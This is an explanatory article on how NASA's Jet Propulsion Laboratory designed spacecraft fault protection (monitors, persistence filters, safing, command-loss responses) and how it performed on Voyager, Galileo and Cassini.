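# Spacecraft fault protection at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, from Voyager to Cassini

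## What is spacecraft fault protection, and what rules did JPL set for it?

Fault protection is the set of provisions, mostly onboard software, that detect faults in a spacecraft and respond to them. Usually, the main computer halts the planned activities, turns off non-essential equipment and keeps a radio receiver on while engineers on Earth work out what went wrong. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, developed the practice on three missions to the outer planets: the twin Voyager probes (launched in 1977), the Jupiter orbiter Galileo (1989) and the Saturn orbiter Cassini (1997).

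The rules come from JPL's *Fault Protection*, an eight-page engineering practice numbered PD-EC-1243 and issued in October 1995, two years before Cassini's launch. Its stated purpose was to eliminate single point failures (breakdowns that could each end a mission), or at least their effects. JPL defined fault protection as the joint design of flight and ground elements to detect and respond to "perceived spacecraft faults". The faults are "perceived" because onboard software has only measurements to work from, and a broken sensor on a healthy tank can produce the same numbers as a working sensor on a failing one. Several of JPL's rules exist because of this ambiguity.

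### Why a distant spacecraft must act alone

A radio signal from Saturn takes between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 24 minutes to reach Earth, according to NASA's *What Time is it in Space?*. Even if engineers responded to a problem as soon as the data arrived, their command would reach the spacecraft about two and a half hours after the event.

It would usually take much longer, because often no one on Earth is receiving the spacecraft's signal. NASA's *Onboard Systems*, a chapter of an introductory guide to space flight, explains that missions rarely get constant tracking. Constant tracking would tie up the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas, and would need staff around the clock. A spacecraft may also turn its antenna away from Earth while it gathers data.

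Some failures develop too quickly for a ground team to stop them. *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, a 2005 conference paper by the JPL engineer Paula Morgan, gives the example of a propellant tank. A valve opens to let in high-pressure gas and should close when the tank reaches the pressure the engine needs. If the valve sticks open, the pressure keeps rising. On Cassini at Saturn, Morgan wrote, it could reach a catastrophic level before the first warning measurement arrived on Earth.

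### From a measurement to a response

The command computer (CCS on Voyager, CDS on Galileo and Cassini) interprets instructions from Earth, collects measurements and runs the high-level fault protection. It also stores the sequence, a list of timed commands that the spacecraft carries out by itself. The attitude control subsystem (AACS) keeps the spacecraft pointed, using Sun sensors, star sensors and gyroscopes to find its orientation. To communicate through its main dish, or high-gain antenna, the spacecraft must point the dish to within a fraction of a degree of Earth. A low-gain antenna covers a much wider angle but, as NASA notes, supports only low data rates. Engineers call the link from Earth the uplink and the link to Earth the downlink. The power subsystem supplies electricity to all of this equipment, and many essential units have a backup.

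Fault protection connects these parts through monitors and responses. A monitor is an onboard check that compares a measurement with a set limit. A response is a preprogrammed series of commands that the spacecraft runs when a monitor requests it. There is usually a persistence filter between the two, a counter or timer that requires the fault indication to last before the response runs.

Suppose engineers set the filter on a tank pressure monitor to ten consecutive readings. A single high reading from a passing electrical disturbance triggers no response, but ten in a row make the monitor request one, which might close another valve. According to Morgan, the filter can also prevent responses to the odd readings some hardware gives while switching on, and give a different monitor, perhaps one closer to the cause, time to detect the fault first. Engineers have to compromise on the filter's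 length because each extra reading gives a real fault more time to do damage.

JPL divided fault protection into two levels. If a subsystem can recover by itself without affecting any other subsystem, its own hardware or software handles the fault. JPL calls this subsystem-internal fault protection. System fault protection, which normally runs in the command computer, handles faults that concern the whole spacecraft. Science instruments may carry their own protection, but they must follow the project's rules if a failure inside them could have effects outside, such as a change in power use. JPL wanted the spacecraft's own protection to work without any instrument or its data.

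An undervoltage, or drop in the power supply, shows why both levels are necessary. The command computer cannot recover the spacecraft while the computer itself is losing power, so power hardware acts first. When the supply has stayed below a set value for a set time, the hardware cuts off the non-essential loads, then signals the command computer, which starts the recovery.

Engineers use failure analysis to decide which faults to monitor. JPL's *Fault Tolerant Design*, a companion practice from September 1995, describes the procedure. Engineers work through the design, asking how each part could fail, what would follow and how serious it would be. They also work backwards from unwanted outcomes to possible causes. Then they change the design and repeat the analysis until the risk falls below a stated goal or another round would cost too much.

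JPL contrasted this approach, in which designers expect failures and compensate for them, with fault prevention, which aims to eliminate failures but can never fully succeed. Compensating for a failure doesn't always require a complete duplicate. A high-gain antenna is usually too big to duplicate, so designers can plan to use a smaller antenna at a lower data rate if it fails. If one of three radioisotope generators fails, software can turn off low-priority equipment and keep most of the mission going. The companion practice also called for equipment that tolerates minor failures, so that the spacecraft switches to its backup units less often.

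### Two weeks

Under JPL's rules, the spacecraft should respond to a fault itself only if a response from the ground is not feasible or practical, or if the fault needs action within two weeks of detection. The ground team handles all other faults. Even when the spacecraft responds, people on Earth remain responsible for diagnosing the failure and, if necessary, returning the spacecraft to normal operation.

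A companion rule requires the spacecraft to remain safe and able to receive commands for at least two weeks after a fault response. If the ground team may need up to two weeks to intervene, the spacecraft must itself handle any fault that would do serious harm before then, and the resulting state must last until the team is ready.

JPL did not explain the two-week figure in 1995. The current edition of its *Design Principles* (JPL, 2025) calls 14 days typical, "based on the interval between ground contacts", and lets the duration vary with the project and the phase of the mission. It adds that one missed tracking session should not be grounds for declaring an emergency. On Cassini, the two weeks were also the time within which the team should be able to recover the spacecraft and restart its sequence, according to *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft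 in Flight* (Morgan, 2011). That allowance became unworkable in 2004, when Cassini began orbiting Saturn and needed three course corrections per orbit. Even if the spacecraft was safe during a two-week wait, it could miss the corrections that kept it on its planned path.

Because engineers on the ground diagnose faults, JPL required enough stored or transmitted data to reconstruct the order of events, with a time tag for each monitor and response that had been active. Telemetry, the stream of measurements that the spacecraft sends to Earth, also had to show which protections were enabled. A further goal was for telemetry to include "high water marks", which record how close each monitor has come to tripping. Engineers can use these to adjust a badly set limit before it causes trouble.

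### What comes first

JPL gave responses four priorities, in this order:

1. Protect critical spacecraft functions.
2. Protect performance and consumables, such as propellant.
3. Disturb the running sequence as little as possible.
4. Make recovery simpler for the ground team, including by providing telemetry.

The order roughly follows how hard each loss is to repair, though JPL did not give reasons for it. A spacecraft that can no longer point or receive commands may be lost permanently, and nobody can replace spent propellant. A lost observation can sometimes be repeated, and extra work for the ground team is a nuisance.

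For the same reason, responses should start with their mildest action and escalate only if that fails. They should not start unless performance is unacceptable or there is a significant risk to the mission or to a subsystem. JPL now explains that reacting to a mere performance problem can disrupt operations, switch equipment off and on unnecessarily, and bring uncalibrated hardware into use.

Safing, or safe mode, is the general response that other fault responses can call on. It stops non-critical activity, turns off non-essential equipment and puts the spacecraft in an attitude where it can communicate and stay within its temperature limits. When these aims conflict, JPL put the safety of the hardware first, the uplink second and the downlink third. Hardware comes first because a radio link to a ruined spacecraft is useless. The uplink outranks the downlink because engineers can send commands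 to a spacecraft that has stopped transmitting and perhaps restore its transmitter, but they can only monitor one that cannot receive. However, JPL required the spacecraft to provide an uplink in the long term, whatever the short-term conflict.

The 1995 practice called for continuous engineering telemetry during safing. Today's required minimum is only a carrier signal, a radio tone without data, which may be intermittent if its timing is predictable.

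### False alarms

A false alarm is a response that starts although nothing has failed. Some responses are harmful in themselves because they may cut the downlink, swap hardware irreversibly, use a lot of propellant or cancel a critical sequence. Where a faulty sensor could trigger one of these, JPL's first defence was to require independent detections that agreed at the same moment. However, a real fault may then go unanswered if one of the detectors has died. To reduce that risk, JPL also set a goal that monitors should detect failed sensors and ignore them.

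The other defence is for false alarms that get through anyway. Entering a response when nothing is wrong must not endanger the spacecraft or the mission. As JPL puts it, "False alarms are inevitable, so the system shouldn't be vulnerable to them." A wrongly set limit can cause one. The rule against endangering the spacecraft may be the most demanding in the practice, since it constrains every response, including those for faults that never happen. It also makes safing tolerable as an all-purpose response. If an unnecessary safing loses only time and some observations, engineers can let uncertain evidence trigger it.

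A false fault indication that never clears could trigger the same response forever. Morgan explained that JPL's responses are therefore self-limiting, meaning the software disables a response once it has run through its last action. The exception is the command loss response, which tries other radio hardware and pointing when no command has arrived for a set time. It repeats until a command gets through, because stopping would leave the spacecraft unreachable.

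### Critical events reverse the order

All of this assumes that the spacecraft can safely stop what it is doing, which isn't true during a critical event. To enter orbit around a planet, for example, a spacecraft must fire its engine at a particular time and for long enough. If a fault response shuts the engine down halfway through and puts the spacecraft into safe mode, the spacecraft will fly past the planet and the mission will be lost, even though the spacecraft is healthy.

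JPL therefore reversed the priorities, so that finishing the event on time takes priority over the safety of the spacecraft until the event is complete. Engineers may disable chosen monitors or responses during the event to limit the harm from a mistaken indication. For the rest of the mission, JPL preferred to leave everything enabled and avoid the risk of a wrong setting. JPL also reduced the requirement that false alarms do no harm to a goal. It has since tightened this rule, and its 2025 rules call for tolerance of false alarms "at all times throughout the mission", as a requirement for its larger missions and as guidance for the rest.

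A fault response may run at the same time as a sequence only if the fault is non-interfering. Morgan defined a fault as non-interfering if neither it nor its response compromises the sequence, and the sequence does not compromise the response. For instance, replacing a failed heater with its backup need not disturb a series of photographs. Any other fault is interfering. In that case, a critical sequence pauses until the response is complete and then continues, while a non-critical sequence is canceled by the response and not restarted by the spacecraft.

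JPL gave no reason in 1995 for leaving the restart to people, but a possible reason is that a sequence's commands assume a particular starting state and particular times. After safing, the instruments are off, the spacecraft may be pointing in a different direction and time has passed, so the next command could be useless or harmful. The cause of the fault is also still unknown. JPL now urges the ground team to send no commands after a fault response until it fully understands what happened and has a recovery plan. Orbit insertion is different because waiting for a diagnosis would guarantee the loss of the mission.

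### What JPL assumed away

Engineers cannot design for every combination of failures, and JPL's written rules limited which ones they had to consider. At a minimum, engineers could assume that only one fault happens at a time and that the next comes no earlier than the end of the response to the first. Morgan added the corollary that the software treats further detections during that interval as symptoms of the original fault. These rules make the design simpler and its behaviour predictable. A spacecraft with 50 possible faults has 50 single cases to analyse but 1,225 pairs, without counting the order in which the two faults occur.

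Fault protection has a gap when a second, unrelated fault occurs during the response to the first, because the software may treat it as a symptom of the first. In 1995, JPL made recovery from several independent faults a goal. By 2025, it required this of its larger missions, provided that the faults occur at different times and affect functionally independent parts. JPL still makes no explicit provision for coincident faults because it considers them too unlikely, but it does not count an older, hidden fault discovered during a recovery as coincident.

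JPL also assumed that a failure in one unit cannot spread to its backup or to another subsystem, and cannot block the switch to the backup. This allows responses to be short, because they can switch to the backup without first checking whether the original failure has damaged it. Hardware designers must instead show through failure analysis that the assumption holds. In the same document, JPL warned of causes that can affect both halves of a redundant pair, including electromagnetic interference and electrical upsets from single particles of radiation. It also admitted that supposedly redundant systems had failed to switch over many times.

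Finally, JPL did not require autonomous protection against sabotage or operator errors, and usually not against design errors, though it allowed such protection. The stated reason was to simplify development. The possible hardware failures are many but finite, while the possible mistakes of programmers and operators have no obvious limit. In flight, fault protection can still respond to some of the excluded errors, because a monitor reacts to a measurement whatever its cause. A badly designed heater, for example, can trip a temperature limit just as a broken one can. Morgan attributed two of Cassini's first six safings to operator error, so responses designed for other purposes did catch some human mistakes. They do not cover errors that no monitor measures, or errors in the fault protection software itself. JPL's current principles go further than the 1995 practice by including operator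 errors among the things that a mission's minimum objectives should survive.

A project could also exempt a failure it considered too improbable to protect against. Before launch, Cassini's managers did this for the main regulator in the propellant pressurisation system, accepting the risk that it might not close properly. Morgan (2011) reported in *Cassini spacecraft post-launch malfunction correction success* that the regulator was leaking when the team first pressurised the tanks, one month into the flight.

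## How did the protection work on Voyager, Galileo and Cassini?

In the 1960s, JPL engineers set out to build a computer that could find and replace its own failed parts. The result, STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing), began operating in a laboratory in 1969. According to science writer Darling's *STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) computer*, JPL originally designed it for the Grand Tour, a planned mission to the outer planets that eventually became Voyager. Voyager flew with simpler computers, but Voyager, Galileo and Cassini all used ideas like STAR's.

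### The STAR computer

A computer can use spare hardware in two main ways. It can run three copies of a circuit all the time and take the majority result, which hides a failure without locating it. Or it can leave the spares switched off until a check detects a failure, then turn one on. *The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer* (Avizienis, Gilley and colleagues, 1971) reported that triplication typically extended a computer's average life by a factor of less than two, whereas early calculations for switched-off spares gave a factor of ten or more. Unpowered parts may also fail less often, and they draw no electricity. The gain depends heavily on detection, because a spare can't help until a check finds the failure.

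STAR's designers built checks into almost every operation. Each number carried a four-bit check value, chosen so that the two added up to a multiple of 15. The number 100, for example, leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 15, so its check value is 5 and the total is 105, or seven times 15. Hardware tested the total whenever a number passed between units. If a fault flipped one bit, the total changed by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 15, so the test caught every such error. The check also works on the results of arithmetic, so the arithmetic unit didn't need a second copy running beside it. For logical operations, where the check doesn't work, the designers ran two copies and compared the results.

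A separate test-and-repair processor checked for units that acted at the wrong time or failed to act. It determined from each instruction what signals the other units should produce and compared them with the actual signals. If they differed, it reset the machine and returned the program to a saved point (rollback), which was enough to deal with a temporary disturbance. If the same unit failed again, the processor cut its power and turned on a spare. Three copies of the test-and-repair processor ran at once and voted, with two more in reserve.

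JPL also designed a smaller version for a spacecraft, but it never flew. This version was limited to 40 pounds and 40 watts, and it needed at least a 95 percent chance of lasting 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years.

### Voyager

JPL reused the command computer design from the Viking Mars orbiters for Voyager. All About Circuits' *The Brains of the Voyager Spacecraft* attributes the choice partly to a proposal to standardise spacecraft computers and partly to NASA's budget cuts after Apollo. The Viking computer had two of every unit, cross-connected so that a unit on one side could work with units on the other. Its two processors could run separately or together. The design was much less ambitious than STAR. Engineers had to decide beforehand which failures mattered and write a routine for each.

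Voyager had a separate computer for attitude control, which Viking lacked, and a third computer for flight data. Hackaday's *The Computers of Voyager* (2024) explains that no single computer fit to fly could have done all the work of a planetary flyby, and that separate machines also kept the engineering teams from competing for the same one. But fault protection now required the command computer to detect trouble in a computer that it did not control step by step. *Computers in Spaceflight*, a history of NASA's onboard computers, cites a proposal for attitude control fault protection from June 1975, about two years before launch.

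*Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition*, a JPL document last updated in 1997, gives the clearest account of Voyager's fault protection, though it describes the software of the 1990s, which may differ from what Voyager carried at launch. The attitude control computer regularly sends the command computer a status message called a power code. In most cases the command computer echoes the code back to confirm receipt. Some codes indicate a failed gyro or power supply, or the loss of the star or Sun reference that the spacecraft uses for pointing. Others indicate a missing heartbeat (a regular signal that shows a computer is running) or a bad or missing echo. The exchange therefore tests both the computers and the link between them.

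Some power codes lead to a command to the power subsystem, while others start a response stored in the command computer. This is one of five fault routines there:

| Routine | What starts it | What it does | Running sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control faults | A power code that reports a fault | Sends a power command or runs a stored response | Continues |
| Command loss | No valid command for a set time | Switches to other receiving hardware | Continues |
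| Radio power loss | A failure signal from the main transmitting equipment | Switches to a backup unit | Continues |
| Computer error | A hardware or software anomaly in the command computer | Puts the computer in a known, idle state until Earth acts | Stops |
| Power check | An undervoltage, or too little power for the command computer | Reduces the load or restores essential functions | Stops, then partly restarts |

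This list includes no general safe mode, and Morgan names only undervoltage and command loss as Voyager's standard responses. The nearest equivalents are the computer error routine, which stops activity, and the power check, which puts the spacecraft in a safe, low-power state. If power to the command computer has fallen too low for reliable operation, the software treats every other unit as having reset too and sends commands to turn the essential functions back on.

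After a power check, the software also restarts the stored antenna pointing commands and the basic science sequence, keeping track of the time so that they resume as if nothing had interrupted them. JPL called this feature rollback too. It conflicts with the later rule that people, not the spacecraft, should restart a canceled sequence. JPL brought the instruments back automatically partly because of the long signal delay and reduced tracking from Earth. It probably helped that Voyager was by then repeating the same simple observations for years, since such a sequence is much safer to resume than the one-time manoeuvres of a planetary flyby.

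By 1997, late in the mission, Voyager's command loss timer allowed six weeks without a command. The routine then tried different combinations of receiving hardware, running up to four times. If nothing worked, the software permanently disabled the routine and a stored backup program took over. This program turned off unneeded heaters, configured some of the instruments and kept sending data. JPL had already stored enough antenna pointing commands to last Voyager 1 until 2020 and Voyager 2 until 2017, so each spacecraft could continue to do useful science even if it could never receive another command.

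### Galileo

Galileo was harder to protect, partly because its two sections moved relative to each other. One normally turned about three times a minute and carried most of the engineering equipment, including the engines and generators. The other could stay still so that its cameras could point at a target. A motorised bearing joined the two and carried power and signals between them.

Much of what JPL published about the protection comes from *Earth Avoidance Study Report* (Mitchell, 1988), which studied what failures could push Galileo into Earth's atmosphere. After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA canceled the upper stage that would have sent Galileo straight to Jupiter. The new route used the gravity of Venus once and of Earth twice, so a spacecraft with plutonium generators would pass close to Earth.

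Galileo's command computer had two halves, or strings. Each could command every function of the spacecraft and collect all critical telemetry. JPL went beyond protection against single faults by requiring that one string still work after two failures in different parts of the computer. The attitude control computer also had duplicate processors, memories and input-output units, which it could swap individually. Galileo had no backup gyros, but it could use its star and Sun sensors if the gyros failed.

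This approach rested on a rough calculation. JPL generally tried to keep the chance of any specific failure below 1 percent over the mission. If two such failures are independent, the chance of losing both a unit and its backup is at most 1 in 10,000. The calculation does not hold if a single cause could disable both units. JPL did examine some pairs of failures that might share a cause or were especially likely or dangerous.

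After any single fault, Galileo's fault protection had to leave the spacecraft operable and safe for at least ten days. It covered more than Voyager's five routines. Besides undervoltage, command loss and radio failure, its programs handled excess pressure and wrong temperatures in the propulsion system, loss of the attitude control computer's heartbeat, alarms from the science instruments, and failures in the command computer. If either computer reset, the response depended on the type of failure and the phase of the mission.

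During safing, Galileo's software could cancel all stored sequences, stop any engine burn in progress and switch to backup equipment. It then left the spacecraft in a state suited to that phase of the mission and waited for the ground team. JPL could let the software cancel sequences freely because it considered only launch and the arrival at Jupiter time-critical. On arrival, Galileo had to relay data from its atmospheric probe and enter orbit. The sequences also checked a shared record of system faults before each turn and each segment of a pulsed burn, and ended if they found a fault.

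During a continuous engine burn, an accelerometer measured the spacecraft's change in speed and normally determined when to stop the engine. A broken accelerometer could end the burn far too early or never end it, so JPL set minimum and maximum burn times. The accelerometer could not stop the engine before the minimum time, and a separate command would stop it if it was still running after the maximum.

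The safety study also describes two devices that JPL added because the existing protection was too slow. Near Venus, a thruster stuck open could turn Galileo away from the Sun and overheat its folded main antenna before the software responded. One new device was a light sensor that triggered a response if the spacecraft turned too far from the Sun. The other blocked electrical signals to a thruster valve when the attitude control computer hadn't issued any. Mitchell put the chance of a thruster sticking, open or closed, before the second Earth flyby at no more than 6.5 percent. That figure excludes the benefit of the new devices, so the real risk was presumably lower.

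Some checks only reported a problem to the ground. Galileo regularly tested most of its attitude control memory by adding up the contents and comparing the total with the expected value. If the two differed, the spacecraft only set an indicator in its telemetry. The ground team had to notice it and decide what to do, which could be too late if the memory failed within two days of a course correction.

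### Cassini

Cassini kept the paired command computers and a separate attitude control computer, but its system protection had a more regular structure. Morgan describes groups of monitors and responses, each run by a program called a fault protection manager. One group, in the command computer, served the whole system, and others were inside the subsystems. Safe mode was now a separate response. The undervoltage and command loss responses both ran it as one of their steps, so engineers did not need to design a new safe state for each fault. Slonski (1996), in *System fault protection design for the Cassini spacecraft*, expected two of Cassini's system responses to be useful on most other spacecraft.

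Attitude control could handle many faults by itself, for example by replacing a failed sensor with its backup. It needed the command computer when a fault endangered more of the spacecraft, for example by threatening its communication with Earth or its temperature.

Attitude control also lends itself to comparing expected with measured behaviour, as STAR's test-and-repair processor did. The attitude control computer commands the spacecraft's turns, so its software can predict how fast the spacecraft should turn. Gyros and star sensors measure the actual motion. If the thrusters fire and the spacecraft doesn't turn as predicted, there is a fault somewhere. A fixed limit on each sensor could miss it, because every individual reading may look normal.

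The comparison doesn't locate the fault, however, because a dead thruster and a dead gyro can both produce a mismatch. The software needs more evidence, perhaps from a second sensor, to tell them apart. The prediction can also be wrong. Cassini's first two safings, in 1998 and 1999, involved a misaligned backup star sensor and an oversensitive attitude control setting, according to Morgan.

### When a generator shorts

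Suppose that one of Cassini's three radioisotope generators develops a short circuit and the power supply drops. Morgan sets out the recovery, which begins in the power subsystem because the command computer may have lost power too:

1. The power subsystem detects that power has stayed below the limit for the length of the persistence filter.
2. It isolates all three generators with diodes, which pass current in only one direction. The healthy generators can then supply the spacecraft without feeding the short.
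3. It turns off all non-essential loads and brings the voltage back under control.
4. It turns on the essential equipment, including the command computer, and sets three status flags, one for each generator.
5. Once the command computer is running, its undervoltage monitor reads the flags, examines the state of each generator and requests the system response.
6. The response removes the isolation from the generators that work and clears their flags. The shorted one stays isolated.
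7. The response runs safe mode. This turns off the instruments, puts the hardware in a safe condition, selects low data rates, switches to a low-gain antenna and selects the primary radio units again.

The power subsystem can act quickly because it isolates all the generators without first identifying which one has failed. Software does that later, since it can run only after the power is back. Without the flags, the command computer might have no record of the undervoltage. Acting quickly also allows critical memories to keep their contents through the power drop. If those contents were lost, the computer could restart but might no longer have the programs and data it needed to recover the spacecraft.

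### When no command arrives

The command loss response handles a fault that the spacecraft can't observe directly. From on board, a broken receiver looks the same as a week in which Earth sends no commands. Cassini therefore had a timer that acted as a very long persistence filter. It counted down once a second from a set value, usually several days, and every command from Earth reset it. If it reached zero, the software treated the spacecraft as unable to receive commands.

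The response began with the mildest steps. It selected a backup oscillator, which provides a reference frequency for the radio, and ran safe mode with the main antenna pointing at the Sun. From Saturn, Earth is always within about six degrees of the Sun, so this attitude also faces roughly towards Earth, accurately enough for a low-gain antenna. Cassini then waited 15 hours for the ground team to try to reach it.

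If no command arrived, the response began swapping radio hardware. Cassini had backup transponders (combined receivers and transmitters), amplifiers and telemetry control units, and it had three antennas. The response changed the configuration or the pointing in stages, waiting five to seven hours after each change. Morgan gives the minimum wait as two round trips of the signal. One round trip is enough to send a command and see its effect, so the second leaves some time for another attempt. Engineers on Earth had to follow the same timetable, because a command meant for one configuration might arrive after the spacecraft had moved to the next.

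The whole chain took about 5 days and 20 hours. At the end, Cassini switched to its other command computer, which started the response again from its own copy of the software. The switch covered the case where the radio was fine but the first computer was failing to process commands. As soon as a command got through, the response stopped, the timer reset and the spacecraft stayed in the configuration that had worked.

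Cassini's command-loss response had to keep trying until it succeeded, because the ground team could not take over before then. The other responses could stop after their final action because the team could then take over.

Repeating the same steps is also sensible because the cause may not be on the spacecraft. Morgan lists failed ground antennas and radio interference among the possible causes. A configuration that failed because an antenna on Earth was broken may work a week later. However, each pass through the loop switches hardware off and on and keeps the spacecraft from its normal work. JPL evidently thought the repetition worthwhile on Cassini, which needed regular commands to follow its planned path around Saturn. Stopping after four attempts made sense for Voyager in the 1990s, because it had no more planets to visit and enough stored instructions to continue without commands.

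## What happened when the responses ran in flight?

During Voyager 2's launch in 1977, its fault protection software repeatedly swapped one gyro for another, although none had failed. The gyros had given brief abnormal readings, which the software treated as failures. NASA's *Voyager Gyro Swap During Launch Phase (1977)* (1996), one of a series of short lessons for later projects, describes the swaps as "alarming" and the protection as unnecessarily enabled. It advises engineers to make sure that stray inputs can't trigger unwanted events while protection is on. Limits that suit a quiet cruise may not suit the rougher conditions of launch. JPL's 1995 rules let engineers disable chosen monitors during critical events.

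### Voyager 2 loses its spare receiver

A second response, in April 1978, had permanent consequences for Voyager 2. The spacecraft had two identical receivers and powered only one at a time (Ludwig and Taylor, *Voyager Telecommunications*). About a year before it reached Jupiter, its command loss timer ran out. According to Hackaday's *How Is Voyager Still Talking After All These Years* (2022), the response switched from the primary receiver to the backup, which turned out to have a bad capacitor.

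The other receiver failed completely. NASA's *Receiver 1 Power Converter Failure on Voyager 2 (1978)* (1996) attributes the failure to screws that were too long, which pushed conductive caps against parts with too little protective coating. The expired timer doesn't show whether the receiver had already failed. Switching receivers was correct if it had, but if Earth had merely sent no commands, the response replaced a working receiver with a damaged one. In either case, the backup's defect could go unnoticed because the backup was normally off.

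The capacitor was part of the circuit that tracked the incoming signal's frequency. Without it, the receiver could pick up only a very narrow band of frequencies, and temperature changes on the spacecraft shifted that band by more than its width. *Voyager Mission Telecommunication Firsts* reports that engineers kept the full command function by continually adjusting the frequency they sent from Earth. But Voyager 2 no longer had a spare receiver, so the stored backup program, which could run the mission without further commands, became much more valuable.

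### Galileo's star scanner calibration

Galileo first entered safing on 15 January 1990, three months after launch and a few weeks before it reached Venus. JPL engineers Basilio and Durham described the incident in a paper on Galileo's recoveries. An earlier calibration of the star scanner, a sensor used for pointing, had not produced all the desired results. The flight team planned to repeat it with commands sent directly from Earth while the stored sequence kept running.

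That morning, telemetry showed that an attitude fault had occurred the previous evening. In response, the attitude control software had stopped using the gyros to estimate the spacecraft's orientation and switched to a mode that relied on the stars and the Sun. The commands were written for the gyro mode, but after much deliberation the team sent them anyway, partly in the hope that the data would help explain the fault.

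Galileo's software had trouble controlling the bearing between the spacecraft's spinning and fixed sections. Monitors tripped, the attitude control computer reset, and system fault protection canceled the sequence and started safing. Engineers reproduced the behaviour on the ground within hours. They concluded that the software had been trying to point the fixed section by the stars when it had no star reference, a weakness nobody had known about.

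The recovery took 23 days. To resume normal operations, Galileo had to find its orientation from the stars again, but safing kept it facing the Sun, and no suitable set of stars was in view from that position. Engineers salvaged nothing from the canceled sequence. They had to send its remaining engineering activities as individual commands, and they cut two days from the start of the next sequence. They worked slowly to protect the observations planned for Venus.

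NASA's *Galileo Spacecraft Safing During Star Scanner Calibration* (1993) gives a different cause, saying that the unintended change of mode affected the sequence only because of "a hardware failure" during it. Basilio and Durham mention no such failure and found no loss of capability. The reproduction on the ground favours their software explanation, though it doesn't rule out a passing hardware problem as well. The practical lesson is the same either way, because in both accounts the team sent commands designed for one spacecraft state to a spacecraft in another. NASA advised engineers to match the expected flight state exactly when testing a sequence, and to examine the effects of any anomaly that changes a basic state.

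### Nine computer resets

Galileo's next nine safings all had the same kind of trigger. One of the command computer's two strings detected a reset signal, notified the other string and shut itself down. The surviving string then put the spacecraft into safing.

During the first of these, on 26 March 1991, Galileo turned off its science instruments, set both sections spinning together and turned towards the Sun. It also cut its data rate from 40 bits per second to 10, according to JPL's *Galileo Unexpectedly in Safing Mode* (1991). Full recovery took 31 days. Restoring the computer took 13 of them, because nobody had done it in flight before and engineers checked each phase before starting the next.

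In the second incident, on 3 May, the string that normally handled telemetry shut down. The other string ran safing correctly but didn't take over the telemetry, so Earth stopped receiving data. Engineers at first suspected a ground station. They found the cause by reviewing the flight software, then commanded the spacecraft to send telemetry through the working string. JPL had already known about this gap in the protection, which was serious because it hid the state of the spacecraft just when the ground team needed to diagnose a fault.

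This time the computer recovery took seven days. Basilio and Durham report that recovery time had fallen from more than four weeks to less than one by the third reset, on 20 July. Practice and prepared commands accounted for some of the gain, but the later recoveries were also easier because Galileo was not running a stored sequence in May or July, so engineers only had to return it to a quiet cruise.

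Six more resets followed in 1993, on 10 and 17 June, 10 and 12 July, 11 August and 24 September. The *Spacecraft Safing Summary* (2000), in NASA's Planetary Data System archive, lists these dates but gives no recovery times.

The resets probably came from the motorised bearing. Its sliding contacts, called brushes, shed conductive debris as they wore. The debris formed leakage paths that burned away before much current could flow, but occasionally a brush lifted for an instant while power was leaking onto it, which tripped the reset signal. The resets did no damage, but each one stopped Galileo's work until engineers could restore it, and they had no way to clean the bearing.

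To avoid losing the stars again, engineers changed safing to skip the turn towards the Sun if Galileo had already determined its orientation and its main antenna was pointing at Earth. They also wanted to skip the turn when the spacecraft was pointing elsewhere. The software only checked whether the spacecraft was following a direction labelled "earth vector", so they could store another direction, such as the Sun's, under that label. This workaround meant that a status flag used by fault protection no longer meant what its name implied.

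They also prepared for another reset before Galileo's flyby of the asteroid Gaspra in October 1991. Because they knew the likely fault, the response to it and the state the flyby sequence needed, they could write the recovery commands in advance. The plan allowed a full recovery in as little as 40 hours, although managers could order a slower one. No reset came before the flyby.

### Did Galileo have a recovery plan?

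NASA's *Galileo Spacecraft Safing Recovery Anomalies* (1995) says that Galileo twice had difficulty recovering from safing, partly because there was no formal recovery plan and because records and software did not reflect the spacecraft's current state. Yet Basilio and Durham say that JPL wrote a recovery plan before launch and that the team had it "in hand" in January 1990.

The two accounts probably differ over what counts as a plan. The prelaunch plan listed general steps, such as finding the cause, determining the spacecraft's exact state and restoring the state needed for the next sequence. JPL had decided against detailed command files because engineers could not know the fault or the spacecraft's state in advance, and covering the possibilities would have taken many files and too much onboard memory. After four safings, Basilio and Durham wrote that the project was still trying to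 develop a detailed plan for general use. NASA may also have had later incidents in mind, since it issued its lesson after the resets of 1993 and two more safings in 1994.

NASA's advice to keep a plan and a log of spacecraft events up to date addresses a weakness of the general approach, because a plan that begins with determining the spacecraft's state depends on the quality of the records.

### Galileo's later safings

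In September 1994, a memory cell in Galileo's command computer failed while the spacecraft was playing back recordings of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9's collision with Jupiter. Galileo entered safing twice, and normal operations resumed after 12 days. In January 1996, a month after Galileo entered orbit around Jupiter, engineers commanded a turn that did not suit the configuration left by the orbit insertion. That August, four commands sent for later execution pushed newly loaded software past its timing limits, and the spacecraft entered safing. This ended the return of data from the first encounter of its orbital tour, but engineers restored normal operations by 1 September, in time for the second encounter.

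Engineers also triggered safing on purpose twice, in 1995 and 1996, because it put every subsystem in a known state before they loaded new software. The Planetary Data System lists 22 other safings between launch and November 1999, 12 of them caused by resets in the command computer. One of those resets, in November 1998, affected both strings at the same time.

Galileo's response on 17 January 2002 may have lost the most science. Clark reported in *Ground controllers coax Galileo out of hibernation* (2002) that a computer reset put the spacecraft into safe mode minutes before its last close flyby of Jupiter's moon Io. Fault protection kept the spacecraft safe, but the flyby couldn't be postponed, and engineers revived Galileo the next day, in time for a few distant pictures.

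### Cassini

The largest change to Cassini's fault protection came after the propellant regulator leaked, a failure that JPL had exempted from protection before launch. Morgan wrote that the leak appeared only a month into the flight and was large enough to change how engineers used the main engine for the rest of the mission. They could no longer test the propulsion system 30 days before the burn that would put Cassini into orbit around Saturn, as they had planned. The leak also created new ways for the tanks to fail, so engineers had to write new protection against both high and low pressure and change some existing routines. They had years to do this before the burn in 2004, but if the regulator had first leaked on the approach to Saturn, the missing protection could have led to the loss of the mission.

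On 12 September 2007, Cassini had just flown past Saturn's moon Iapetus and had been sending back the data for only a few minutes. A cosmic ray (a high-energy particle from outside the solar system) then struck an electronic switch and cut the power to a radio amplifier. The transmission stopped, fault protection ran, and Cassini entered safe mode. Because the spacecraft had been in contact with Earth, controllers noticed at once and quickly restored proper communication.

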